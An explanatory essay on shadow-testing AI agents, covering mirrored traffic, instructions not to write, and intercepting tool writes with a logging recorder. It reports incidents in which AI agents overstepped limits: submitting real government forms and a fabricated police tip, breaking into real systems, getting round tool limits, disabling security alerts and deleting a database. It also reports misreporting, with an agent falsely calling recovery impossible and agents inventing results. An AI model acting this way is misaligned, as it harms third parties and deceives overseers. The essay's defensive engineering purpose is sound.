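# Blocking real writes in shadow runs of AI agents

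## Shadow deployment and the view that discarding the answer is enough

A shadow run tests a new system, the candidate, on real work alongside the incumbent, the person or system that already does that work. Both receive the same inputs, but customers deal only with the incumbent, and the candidate's results should affect nobody. The people running the trial compare the candidate with the incumbent before deciding whether it can take over. Software teams have worked this way for more than a decade, and hospitals use a version of the method to try out diagnostic models.

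Shadow deployment is harder to use with AI agents. An agent is a language model that operates outside software through tool calls, which are structured requests such as a database query, a payment or an email. The agent makes these calls while it is still working on the task, so it can change things in the world before it produces an answer. Engineers have four main ways of trying to keep a shadow run harmless. They can discard the agent's answer, tell the agent not to write anything, intercept and record each write, or let the writes succeed in a copy or a simulation. Discarding the answer is the simplest, and knowing where it works and where it fails makes the other three easier to understand.

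### Copying requests and serving one answer

Teams test on live inputs because prepared tests miss some cases. The questions people send to a system change over time, and tianpan.co's *Shadow Traffic for AI Systems* (2026) says that a test set not updated for six months no longer represents them. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015), which announced a software library for replacing critical code, adds that old software leaves faulty records in the database, that users come to rely on how it handles them, and that nobody writes a test for a malformed record they do not know exists.

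The set-up that tianpan.co describes has three layers. A capture layer at the gateway copies each incoming request. The original goes to the incumbent as usual, and the copy goes to the candidate after the incumbent's response has been sent, so the user waits no longer than before. The other two layers compare the responses and analyse the differences. *Shadow Testing*, a page in Microsoft's engineering playbook, describes the same arrangement but calls the incumbent V-Current and the candidate V-Next. The team keeps V-Next's responses for comparison and returns none of them to users.

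Diffy, a tool that Twitter created and Microsoft recommends, automates the comparison. Its premise is that a team can treat the old and new versions as equivalent if they return similar responses to a large and varied enough set of requests. Because Diffy compares only responses, a new version that returned the right text but also charged the customer a second time would pass.

Many teams do the copying in a service mesh, a layer of small proxy programs that carry the network traffic between an organisation's services. Istio's *Mirroring*, the tutorial for one such mesh, goes through the procedure with a test service named httpbin:

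1. The engineer starts two versions of httpbin, v1 and v2, and turns on an access log for each.
2. A routing rule sends all traffic to v1. After one test request, v1's log has one line and v2's log has none.
3. The engineer adds a few lines to the rule. All traffic still goes to v1, and the proxy now also sends a copy to v2. A percentage setting limits the copying to a fraction of requests; without it, the proxy copies everything.
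4. After a second test request, v1's log has two lines and v2's log has one.

The proxy adds "-shadow" to the host name in each copied request, so "cluster-1" becomes "cluster-1-shadow". It sends the copy as "fire and forget" and discards v2's response. Envoy, the proxy Istio uses for this, can also mirror requests without Istio. Envoy's *Route mirroring policies* shows a short configuration entry that names the group of servers that will receive the copies. Cortex's *Requests mirroring to secondary cluster*, which applies the feature to a store of monitoring data, guarantees that the client always gets the primary cluster's response and that the secondary cluster's speed and availability do not affect requests to the primary.

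That guarantee covers only the response and the waiting time. In Istio's tutorial, v2's log records a completed request, with status code 200 (success) and a response of 361 bytes, so v2 did the entire job before the proxy threw away the result. This is harmless in the tutorial because the test request only asks httpbin to report back the headers it received. The "-shadow" mark adds little protection. A service could in principle look for the mark and hold back its writes, but the mark is on the incoming request, and the service's own calls to databases and payment providers do not carry it unless somebody builds that in.

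GitHub's library does the same thing inside a single program. A programmer wraps the old code, which GitHub calls the control, together with the new code. At each call, the library runs both in random order, records whether the results match and how long each took, and returns the control's result. If the new code crashes, the library records the error instead of passing it on, so the rest of the program behaves as if the new code were not there.

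### The case for discarding

Microsoft claims that this method has "zero impact" on production, and there is a sound argument for the claim. A system can affect the world through somebody who receives its answer and acts on it, or directly while it is producing the answer. Discarding the answer prevents every effect of the first kind, so if there are none of the second kind, no effects remain.

The argument does not depend on the candidate's quality, because even a candidate that is wrong every time does no harm. It also does not depend on the candidate's cooperation, since the candidate cannot affect what the proxy does with its response. The candidate runs unmodified, with its real inputs and connections, so the team observes the same system it would later put into service. The other three views all have to give up part of that last advantage.

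The clearest cases come from medicine. *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), from the CANAIRI collaboration on clinical AI trials, defines a silent trial, or shadow trial, as integrating an AI system into the operational systems it is intended for without affecting patient care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed and will need surgery. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions and kept them from the clinicians. The model had scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data, using a standard measure of discrimination where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It scored 0.50 on 523 kidneys from the silent trial and, at its chosen threshold, classed every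 one as obstructed. Much of the drop came from a difference in file formats, because the team had trained the model on JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the score to 0.85, and a retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Because the clinicians never saw the predictions, the model's errors sent no child to surgery. Radiologists were likewise unable to see the AI outputs in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires that outputs stay out of the medical record. In all of these cases the model produces only a finding, which can reach a patient only through a clinician who reads it.

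### The agent loop

A diagnostic model takes an input and returns an output, while an agent runs a model in a loop. The agent's model receives a task and a list of available tools, and it produces either a final answer or a tool call. If it produces a call, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the tool's response to the model's input. The model then runs again and produces another call or the final answer. The loop may run once or several dozen times.

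Van Dongen and Guardiani (2026), in *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, describe a fraud-detection agent with a tool that scores how suspicious a transaction is from 0 to 10. The agent calls the tool, gets a score of 8, and takes its next step based on that score. Computing the score changes nothing for the customer. But if the next step is a call that freezes the customer's account, the freeze takes effect when the call goes through, which may be several steps before the agent reports to anyone.

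The case that will serve from here on is a request to a shop. A customer who paid $120 for an order asks for $45 back because one item arrived broken. The support agent makes four tool calls:

1. It reads the order and gets back the items, the prices and the payment reference.
2. It issues a refund of $45 and gets back a confirmation.
3. It emails the customer to say that the money is on its way.
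4. It closes the ticket.

Only then does it produce its final answer, a line or two stating that it refunded $45 for a broken item.

Suppose the shop wants to try a new agent on such requests. It copies each request to the candidate, gives it the same tools as the current agent, and discards its final answer, a short summary that nobody was going to act on. Each agent reads the order and refunds $45, so the shop keeps $30 of the original $120 instead of $75. The customer gets two emails, and the ticket system receives two instructions to close the same ticket.

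The payment system may well allow the second refund, because a rule that caps refunds at the price paid would accept $90 on a $120 purchase. If the customer had asked for the full $120, the same rule would have blocked the second refund, and a team that happened to test with full refunds might have concluded that its shadow run was safe.

The amount lost also depends on timing. The two refunds add up to $90 if both agents read the order before either refund appears on it, which is likely when the proxy sends the copy immediately. In tianpan.co's arrangement, the candidate starts after the incumbent has responded. Its first read may then show a closed ticket and an order with $45 already refunded, and a candidate that works properly would take no further action. No money is lost in that case, but the team has tested the candidate on a finished case instead of the open one it meant to test.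 If the candidate starts at the same moment as the incumbent and works faster, the incumbent can find the candidate's refund on the order and do nothing further. The customer then gets the candidate's decision, even though the shadow run was not supposed to affect customers.

Jallipalli describes the same failure in *The 7 Levels of AI Shadow Modes*. At his second level, an application sends each request to both the old and the new agent, returns the old agent's result and logs the new one's. If the new agent can issue refunds, it refunds real customers even though its result is only logged. The post is one developer's account and contains no incident figures, but the failure follows from the order of steps in the loop. His remedy is to intercept the refund call and give the agent a stub reply, a fixed placeholder for the tool's real response. Higher on his scale, he moves the copying of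 requests from the application into Istio, mainly to spare users the delay, but this doesn't change what the new agent's tools can do.

*The Agent Backfill Problem* (tianpan.co) distinguishes three ways of running past cases through a new model. Eval replay runs a sample of old inputs in a sandbox and scores the outputs. Decision replay records what the new model would have done, without doing any of it. Action replay lets the new model take the actions, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. If a team discards only the candidate's final answer and leaves its tools live, its shadow run is action replay on live inputs, though the team thinks of it as decision replay. The candidate is then acting on customers whose cases the incumbent is handling at the same time.

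Mirroring can cause a second refund even without a second agent. The proxy agentgateway can copy a chosen share of requests to another server. It handles the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so the copied requests can be tool calls. If the other server is connected to the live payment provider, a copied refund call issues another refund.

### What engineers already knew about requests that write

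People who mirror ordinary web traffic faced this problem long before agents existed. GitHub said the most important caveat about its library was that it is "dangerous and incorrect" to run code as a candidate if that code writes to the same database as the control or invalidates a cache. GitHub therefore used the library only on read operations. The permissions check in its example fits that rule because checking whether a user may copy a repository changes neither the user nor the repository.

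In a guide to deployment and testing patterns, Google lists "zero production impact" as a benefit of shadow tests, reasoning that bugs in a service that handles only duplicated traffic cannot reach production. It also cautions that customers could pay twice if a team shadow-tests a shopping cart's payment service, and it makes the team responsible for ensuring that shadow tests trigger no side effects. Zero impact therefore depends on the team preventing side effects, which mirroring does not do. Microsoft states the benefit without this condition. Its claim holds if V-Next is a fully separate environment, with its own databases and no connection to outside companies, but an agent with live tools is not in such an environment. KodeKloud warns in its course notes that traffic mirrored by Istio can still trigger side effects, and it advises against mirroring requests with irreversible consequences,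 such as charging a payment, unless the receiving service can handle them safely.

*Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable services, describes a subtler version of the problem. It covers "traffic teeing", in which a copy of the traffic goes to a test deployment that discards its responses. In systems that keep state, the copied traffic can cause deployments that look independent to affect each other in unexpected ways. If both share a cache, each request arrives twice and the second finds its data already there, so the cache looks more effective than it would be in real use. This makes the candidate's speed figures unreliable, even though it has written nothing to any business record.

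HelpMeTest's *Shadow Testing* collects four remedies for mirrored writes, and they fare unevenly with the refund agent.

The candidate can write to a separate database, which protects the shop's own records. A separate database does not stop the refund or the email if the payment provider and the mail service belong to other companies and act on the requests they receive.

The team can mirror only GET requests, which fetch data, and leave out the types that create, change or delete it. In an ordinary web service, the type of the incoming request is a fair guide to what will follow. But a customer's message to an agent typically arrives as a single POST request, whether the agent ends up looking something up or paying somebody, so a filter at the entrance would drop either every conversation or none. Datadog's shadowing platform applies the read-only rule at a more useful point. It runs duplicated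 production requests through production services with read-only access, so the restriction holds wherever the request leads. This approach also works for agents, although the team can't observe what an agent does after a refund if it can't issue one. Google has a similar reservation about artificial load on billing systems, where test traffic could lead to real card charges. Engineers can avoid dangerous code paths, but this leaves those paths untested, and they make up most of a refund agent's work.

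A third remedy relies on idempotency keys, which are labels that let a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. They exist for retries. If the connection drops after a payment request, the program sends the request again with the same key and the provider does not pay twice. HelpMeTest says full mirroring may work where such keys make duplicate writes safe, but advises careful checking first. *The Agent Backfill Problem* derives the key from the identity of the decision and the type of action, so the incumbent's and candidate's separate decisions would produce two keys and two refunds. The team could force both agents to use one key, but the provider would then pay whichever request came first. If that was the candidate's, the customer would receive the amount the candidate chose, even if the incumbent, whose decision is meant to count, had chosen a different one.

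The fourth remedy is to stub the side effects or switch them off while the rest of the service runs normally. Google similarly recommends replacing third-party systems and data stores with stubs or simulated services. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) defines shadow traffic for agents as mirrored live requests with side effects suppressed and the candidate's tool calls sent to mocked or read-only endpoints.

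All four remedies add something to discarding the answer. Nobody in this literature who directly addresses writes argues that discarding alone is enough. The unqualified claims of zero impact come from descriptions that leave writes out, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

### Three strengths of "non-consequential"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "harmless", which can mean several things. We can usefully define "non-consequential" at three levels of strictness, each of which includes the one before.

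In the weakest sense, a run is non-consequential if it leaves the system of record unchanged. This is the store that an organisation treats as authoritative for some fact, such as its ledger, customer database or ticket system. In the middle sense, the run must also affect no outside party, so no customer, supplier or bank receives a message or payment because of it. In the strongest sense, it must also use up none of the resources it shares with real work, such as money, quotas (the number of requests a provider accepts in a given period) and locks (temporary holds on a database record that make other programs wait).

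A candidate can easily satisfy the weak sense without satisfying the middle one. If it writes to its own database but sends mail through the live mail service, it leaves every record intact and still emails the customer. That email stays in the customer's inbox, whereas a damaged record can sometimes be restored from a backup.

What discarding the answer achieves depends on what the system can do before it answers:

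| System in shadow, with only its answer discarded | System of record unchanged | No outside party affected | Nothing shared used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic model on its own computer, predictions hidden from clinicians | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from staff time |
| Web service that only reads, connected to the production database | Yes | Yes | No: database load, caches |
| Web service with a separate database and the live mail service | Yes | No | No |
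| Agent whose tools only read | Yes | Yes | No: model fees, quotas |
| Agent that can refund, email and close tickets | No | No | No |

The entries for agents whose tools only read assume that a read really changes nothing, which is not true of every tool.

The last column has hardly any clear passes. Kwong and colleagues come close, since their program runs on a local computer and sends no data over the internet. GitHub ran experiments only on reads but still warned that they could hurt performance, and advised teams to introduce them slowly and end them once they had gained enough confidence. Jallipalli notes that mirroring all traffic to a second language model doubles what a team pays for model use, and suggests copying only a selection of requests. velobot-wiki's *Shadow Traffic and Dark Launches*, an anonymous engineering page and so a weak source, says a mirrored request can use up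 rate-limited quota, in addition to the more familiar problems of charging cards and sending emails.

For many trials the middle sense is enough, and a shop may be content to pay for twice the model use for a few weeks. But if the trial exhausts a quota, even the middle sense can fail to hold. Suppose the shop's order system accepts 100 lookups a minute and the incumbent makes 60. A candidate that only reads, and makes the same number of lookups, brings the total to 120, so the order system rejects 20. Unless the incumbent has priority, some of the rejected lookups will come from its conversations with real customers.

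## The view that the agent can be told not to write

Discarding the refund agent's answer doesn't prevent real writes, because the agent acts before it answers. The easiest fix is to add a sentence to its instructions telling it to handle the request as usual, but not to issue refunds, send emails or close tickets, and to finish by describing what it would have done. The candidate keeps its live tools, so only its compliance with the instruction prevents real writes.

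### What an instruction offers

The team needs only a minute to write an instruction telling the agent not to write, and can revise it the same afternoon, whereas building a working copy of the shop's payment and ticket systems is a project in itself.

The candidate also gets real responses up to the point where it would write. It reads the customer's actual order, including the prices and any errors in the record, and decides on a refund from the same information as the incumbent. If it would pay $45, the team can compare that with what the incumbent paid. The team learns less about later steps, because the candidate never receives a confirmation of the refund and has to guess at its contents when describing the email it would have sent.

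The argument is strongest for agents that use a browser on other people's websites. A shop can alter its own ticket system for a trial, but a team testing whether an agent can fill in a government form does not control the form, and the agency may offer no test version. The team can tell the agent to fill in the form and stop before submitting it, an instruction that works immediately on any site. Plenty of testing already happens on live sites. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that the public web-search benchmarks developers use to compare models run on the live internet by default.

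Defenders can also argue that a well-aligned agent should obey the instruction. If an agent ignores "issue no refunds" during a trial, the shop could hardly trust it to keep to a refund limit in service, so the instruction also tests the agent. Some evidence suggests that agents respect restrictions better in real work than in laboratory tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable production work. All six succeeded more often in production. A shadow run uses production inputs, so an agent's compliance there may be closer to the production rate. Some failures would still remain, and with live tools each one can reach a customer.

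### Three unwanted form submissions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. As in a shadow run, a capable agent could reach a live website where the people running the test did not want it to write, although these were not shadow runs with an incumbent doing the same job.

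In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because, according to Search Engine Journal, it expected another confirmation page. If so, the model was trying to comply but was wrong about how the website worked. Some sites show a review page after the user presses "Continue" or "Submit", while others accept the form immediately, and the button's label often does not make clear which will happen.

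Better wording would probably have prevented this. An instruction such as "Stop when you have filled in the last field, and press no button" does not require the model to predict what a button does. But on a form of several pages, the agent has to press a button to reach page two, so this instruction limits the trial to the first page. To test the later pages, the team would have to go back to relying on the model's guess about which button is final.

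A different evaluation gave an unreleased research model a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model went to the agency's real website and submitted the real form. This happened several times, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. Anthropic withheld the agency's name. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, an article on a small AI news site, identifies the agency as the State Department and counts 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of them processed.

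A ban on submitting forms would not have suited this evaluation, because filling in and submitting the practice copy was a legitimate task. The model lacked an instruction for what to do if the copy was unavailable. "If the practice form does not open, stop and report it" would have given it an acceptable way to finish, but somebody would have had to foresee the problem. A more general instruction, "If you cannot do the task as described, stop and say so", could cover failures that nobody foresees. It addresses the pattern that Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Many of the cases in the report began with unclear or impossible tasks.

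How reliably an instruction not to write restrains an agent seems to depend on the model. Some evidence comes from incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later re-ran the models from points partway through the incidents, changing the evidence available to them. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These experiments are indirect evidence about prompts, because they changed clues in the environment and not the wording of an instruction, but they suggest that an instruction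 that restrains one model may do little to restrain another.

In the break-ins, the models repeatedly treated real systems as part of a simulation after prompts described the exercise as cut off from the internet. A shop that tells its candidate "this is only a test" risks encouraging the same mistake, even though the order, the customer and the payment account are real. It would be safer for the instruction to say that the tools are live and that any write will affect a customer.

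The case that reached the police again involved Claude Haiku 4.5. On 18 July 2026 the model was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. One was a Philadelphia police webpage about an unsolved homicide, with a form for tips. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. The police system marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission more than two months later.

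The instructions had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". This is the strongest case for better wording, because "submit no forms" would have covered what the model did. But search boxes and newsletter sign-ups are also forms, so a complete ban would have ruled out many harmless tasks. The instructions could have made exceptions for searches and other harmless forms, but such a list covers only the situations its writers thought of, and an agent on randomly chosen pages will meet others.

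The instructions could have stated a principle instead, such as "do nothing that another person will receive or act on". That would allow a search and forbid a police tip, but the model would still have to judge who will receive what. The existing ban on "anything destructive" already required a similar judgement, and the model did not treat a fabricated statement to the police as destructive. Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, which would explain why a rule about harm did not stop it. Anthropic's response went beyond the wording of the instructions. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, the company ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones.

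An instruction meant to prevent writes can also cause one if it is worded too broadly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. In the shop, a candidate told not to send emails might change a live setting by switching off the automatic receipts that the payment system sends to every customer.

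Not all of these cases can be attributed to weak models. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* had described the model responsible for the police tip as "substantially more aligned than its predecessor". The October report also includes newer models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, used link-shortening services to get around length limits on a tool for fetching webpages. A good overall assessment gives a team some idea of how often to expect trouble, but it does not establish that the candidate will obey a particular instruction on a particular website.

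### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, wrote in a series of posts that a Replit coding agent had deleted a database without permission. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recounts the incident but does not report what Lemkin had told the agent beforehand. An agent can act without permission even if nobody has forbidden the action, so the account is good evidence that an agent with live access may make a destructive write nobody asked for, but weaker evidence about whether agents obey an explicit ban.

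Replit reversed the deletion using saved checkpoints, although the agent had told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible. A company spokesman later blamed hallucination, in which a model produces false statements. Similar errors could mislead a team whose shadow run relies on instructions, because such a run typically ends with the candidate's own description of what it did and what it would have done. A model that misunderstands its situation can get both the action and the description wrong, so the team needs to compare the description with the tool logs, even if the candidate reports that it wrote nothing.

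Checkpoints also help less with actions outside an organisation's own systems, such as the refund and the email. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and other such actions are harder to undo.

### How rare failures add up

A defender of instructions can accept all these cases and reply that they are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a candidate told not to write nevertheless makes a real write in 0.1% of its runs, or one in a thousand, and that each run is independent of the others. Nobody has measured this rate for a refund agent. Each run then stays clean with probability 0.999, and the probability that *n* runs all stay clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times:

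P(no real write in *n* runs) = 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

If one run in 1,000 makes a real write, the chance that a trial of 1,000 runs has none is about 0.37, so the trial is more likely than not to include at least one. In 10,000 runs, the expected number with a real write is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. A shop that copies 100 requests a day to the candidate reaches 10,000 runs in a little over three months. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds to thousands of times, which also reveals rare abnormal behaviour.

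The same figures show why a trial with no real writes is weak evidence. If the true rate were 0.1%, more than a third of teams that tried 1,000 runs would see none and might conclude that the instruction works. If it were 0.3%, about 5% of teams would still see none. By the usual statistical convention, 1,000 clean runs therefore rule out only rates above roughly 0.3%, and a rate of 0.3% would mean about 30 affected runs in the next 10,000. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. The candidate has live tools in all of these runs, so the team can measure the failure rate only by exposing real customers to the failures.

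Treating the runs as independent is generous, because a fault like the practice form's failure to load can affect many runs close together, and the real submissions did recur within one evaluation. Suppose the shop's tool for reading orders breaks down on one day in a hundred, and that on such a day the candidate looks for another way to finish and makes a real write in 10% of its runs. On every other day it makes none. The average is still 0.1%, but a ten-day trial of 1,000 runs now has about a 90% chance of staying clean, because it will probably not include a bad day. If it does include one, about ten real writes will occur that day. OpenAI says more generally that rare failures may require prolonged observation to detect.

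The true rate could also be much lower than 0.1%. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of security exercises in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs in total, or about 0.004%. Even at that rate, a team would have about a 35% chance of at least one serious event over 10,000 runs. The comparison is rough, because the search counted only serious intrusions and missed an incident that a later search found.

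### The instruction as a second layer

Instructions are easier to defend as one safeguard among several than as the only one. After the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that secure infrastructure is only one of several necessary layers of defence, and that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". The company also believed that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. On this view, the team needs a barrier outside the model and relies on the model's good conduct when that barrier fails.

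Anthropic's own repairs fit that description. The company is modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely, but it has also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and deployed a classifier, a program that looks for signs of an attempted escape from a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs. In IT Brew's article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC similarly advises businesses to let agents coordinate the work but leave critical steps, such as updating a database, to a fixed script.

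Combining the instruction with a barrier could make real writes much rarer. Suppose the barrier lets through 1% of attempted writes, and the instructed candidate attempts one write per thousand runs, as before. If the two failures are independent, a real write happens in one run in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001). A trial of 10,000 runs would then have about a 10% chance of a real write, compared with about ten real writes under the instruction alone. These numbers are also illustrative, and the two failures may well have a common cause. If a tool that issues refunds has a name that sounds like a lookup, engineers may forget to block it, and the model may treat it as read-only and call it. The instruction then adds little protection where the barrier is missing.

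The wording also has to change once a barrier outside the model blocks writes. "Do not issue refunds" makes sense when nothing else stands between the candidate and the payment provider. With a barrier in place, it makes the trial less informative, because an obedient candidate never attempts the call and the team never sees the amount, the payment reference or the order of steps it would have used. The team has only the candidate's description, which can leave out an error that the real call would contain. A more useful second-layer instruction leaves the ordinary work unrestricted and addresses ways around the barrier. It tells the candidate to use only the tools provided, not to look for another route if one of them fails, and to stop and report when the task cannot go on.

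## The view that each write must be intercepted and recorded

When a refund agent's model calls the refund tool, the program around the model sends the actual request to the payment provider. A team that controls this program can make it record the request instead of sending it. Several of the guides already mentioned recommend some form of this component, called an intent recorder.

A recorder intercepts writes whatever the model does. The candidate agent also doesn't need to be told to hold back, so it makes the same refund call it would make in production, and the team can see that call.

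Recorder failures are also easier to detect than failures of instructions, which can be rare and hard to predict. If a recorder lists the refund tool as a lookup, it lets every refund through, so one test call usually exposes the mistake.

### The recorder step by step

The team prepares two tables before the trial. One gives each tool a class, read or write, and filling it in is harder than it sounds. The other gives each tool's schema, the formal description of the arguments it accepts. The recorder then handles every tool call like this:

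```
handle(call):
    class = CLASSES.get(call.tool, UNKNOWN)

    if class == READ:
        reply = execute(call)        # the only line that reaches a real tool
        versions_read.update(reply)
        LOG.append(run, step, call, class, reply)
        return reply

    if class == UNKNOWN:
        reply = "Error: this tool is not available."
    else if call.arguments do not fit SCHEMAS[call.tool]:
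        reply = the error the real tool gives for bad arguments
    else:
        reply = make_stub(call)

    LOG.append(run, step, call, class, versions_read, reply)
    return reply                     # nothing on this path runs a tool
```

In the refund case, the candidate's first call reads the order. The recorder passes this call on, and the candidate gets the real prices. The recorder intercepts the calls to issue the refund, send the email and close the ticket. It logs each one and returns a made-up reply.

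Blocking unknown tools by default protects the shop when somebody changes the tools during the trial. Suppose the payments team adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to tell the people running the shadow run. The tool has no entry in the table, so the recorder withholds the call. The same rule will sometimes withhold a harmless new lookup, which is a much less serious mistake than making a real payment. The trial loses some information until an engineer notices the withheld calls in the log and adds the tool to the table.

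The schema check keeps the stub from accepting malformed calls that the real tool would reject. If the candidate leaves out the payment reference, the real refund tool would reject the call and the candidate would have to fix it. A stub that accepted anything would hide the fault until the agent went live. Many models handle such rejections badly. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave six open models tool errors that named the value to change, and five of them made the corrected call in only 2% to 80% of cases.

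On the lower path, the recorder writes to the log before it replies. If that write fails because the disk is full, the program stops with an error and the shop loses one run of its trial. No refund goes out, because nothing on that path can send one.

### What to write down

A useful log entry for the $45 refund would look something like this:

```
{
  "run": "shadow-0412",
  "step": 2,
  "time": "09:14:31",
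  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "class": "write",
  "arguments": {
    "order": "A-2291",
    "payment": "pay_7Q4",
    "amount_cents": 4500,
    "reason": "item arrived broken",
    "idempotency_key": "A-2291-refund-1"
  },
  "versions_read": { "order A-2291": 17 },
  "stubs_before": 0,
  "executed": false,
  "reply": {
    "status": "succeeded",
    "refund_id": "re_shadow_0412_2",
    "amount_cents": 4500
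  }
}
```

The team can use the run number to find what the incumbent did with the same ticket. The step number preserves the order of events, so a reviewer can see whether the candidate promised the money before or after asking for the refund.

The log needs to include each call's complete arguments. For a $45 refund, the candidate might send 45 to a tool that counts in cents. The call would pass the schema check, which accepts any positive whole number. In service, the customer would receive 45 cents, but the agent's final answer would still report a $45 refund. A log with only the tool names and the final answer would not show the error. However, complete arguments also put customers' addresses and messages in the log, so the shop has to protect it as carefully as the records they came from.

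The entry also records the reply, because later calls depend on it. If the candidate's email quotes refund number re_shadow_0412_2, a reviewer can see that the candidate copied the number from the stub rather than inventing it. The field "stubs_before" counts the made-up replies the candidate received before this call. It is 0 for the refund, 1 for the email and 2 for closing the ticket. The refund entry is the strongest evidence in the log because the candidate made that decision using only real data.

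The number 17 is the version of the order that the candidate read. Many databases increase a record's version number with each change. If the incumbent's refund moved the order from version 17 to version 18, an entry with 17 means that the candidate worked from the same version as the incumbent, and an entry with 18 means that the candidate may have seen a case the incumbent had already finished.

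The recorder should take the version number from the tool's response, not from the model. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had three small open models propose changes to simulated infrastructure and state which version of the record they had read. The experimenters then altered some of the records and replayed the proposals against a check that refuses a write if the version has changed. The check let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the version the model had stated, and in none when it used the version the surrounding program had noted. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini stated a different version from the one it had been shown, though others copied the number almost perfectly.

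A changed version is a reason to review a case but not enough to discard it. An order also moves to version 18 if the warehouse adds a packaging note, which has no bearing on the refund. In a database test by Zheng and colleagues, checking the recorded versions blocked 80% of the writes that followed a harmless change, while checking the relevant facts blocked none. For the shop, the fact to compare is how much of the order's price had already been refunded when the candidate read the order.

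The agent must not be able to edit the log. This is easy to arrange if the agent has only the shop's four tools, but harder if it can run commands on the same computer. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) uses a hash chain to protect the records of a tool-call firewall. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later change to any entry breaks the chain, and a digital signature shows which agent's key signed the entry. The chain reveals tampering but does not prevent it, and if someone removes the newest entries, the shorter chain still looks intact. Somebody therefore has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

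### What to reply

When the recorder blocks a write, such as a refund, it still has to return a response, because the candidate model's next step depends on it. That response is the weak point of this approach, since every version of it is untrue in some way.

These are the likely results of four replies to the $45 refund call:

| Reply | Likely next step | What the log then contains |
|---|---|---|
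| "Permission denied" | Stop, or tell the customer that the refund failed | One refund, perhaps an apology |
| "Request timed out" | Read the order, find no refund, try again | Two or more refunds |
| The same "ok" for every tool | Email the customer without a refund number | A refund, a vague email, a closed ticket |
| Success with an invented refund number | Email the customer the number, close the ticket | A refund, a complete email, a closed ticket |

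Returning an error is nearly honest, because the candidate learns that no refund took place. But it also keeps the team from observing the behavior it wanted to see. A good agent responds to a refused refund by reporting the problem, so it never writes the email confirming the payment. A reviewer who reads only the agent's apology might mark it as a failure.

Agents also respond to refusals in ways that have little to do with refunds. In one experiment, Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent tasks that needed data from a service that refused it access. With the model Qwen3-8B, the agent reported the problem in four of six runs and wrote a file of made-up results in the other two. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it reported the problem in three runs and made up results in three. The equivalent in the shop would be an email promising the customer money after the payment system had refused the refund.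 A team would want to know if its agent did this, but if it stubbed every refund with a refusal, it would never test how the agent handles normal refunds.

How the error reaches the model also matters. When the researchers repeated the refusal in a new message and added a sentence saying that retrying would not help and that the agent should tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. The test is small, with six tasks per model, but it suggests that a bare error code is a poor way for a recorder to make the candidate stop.

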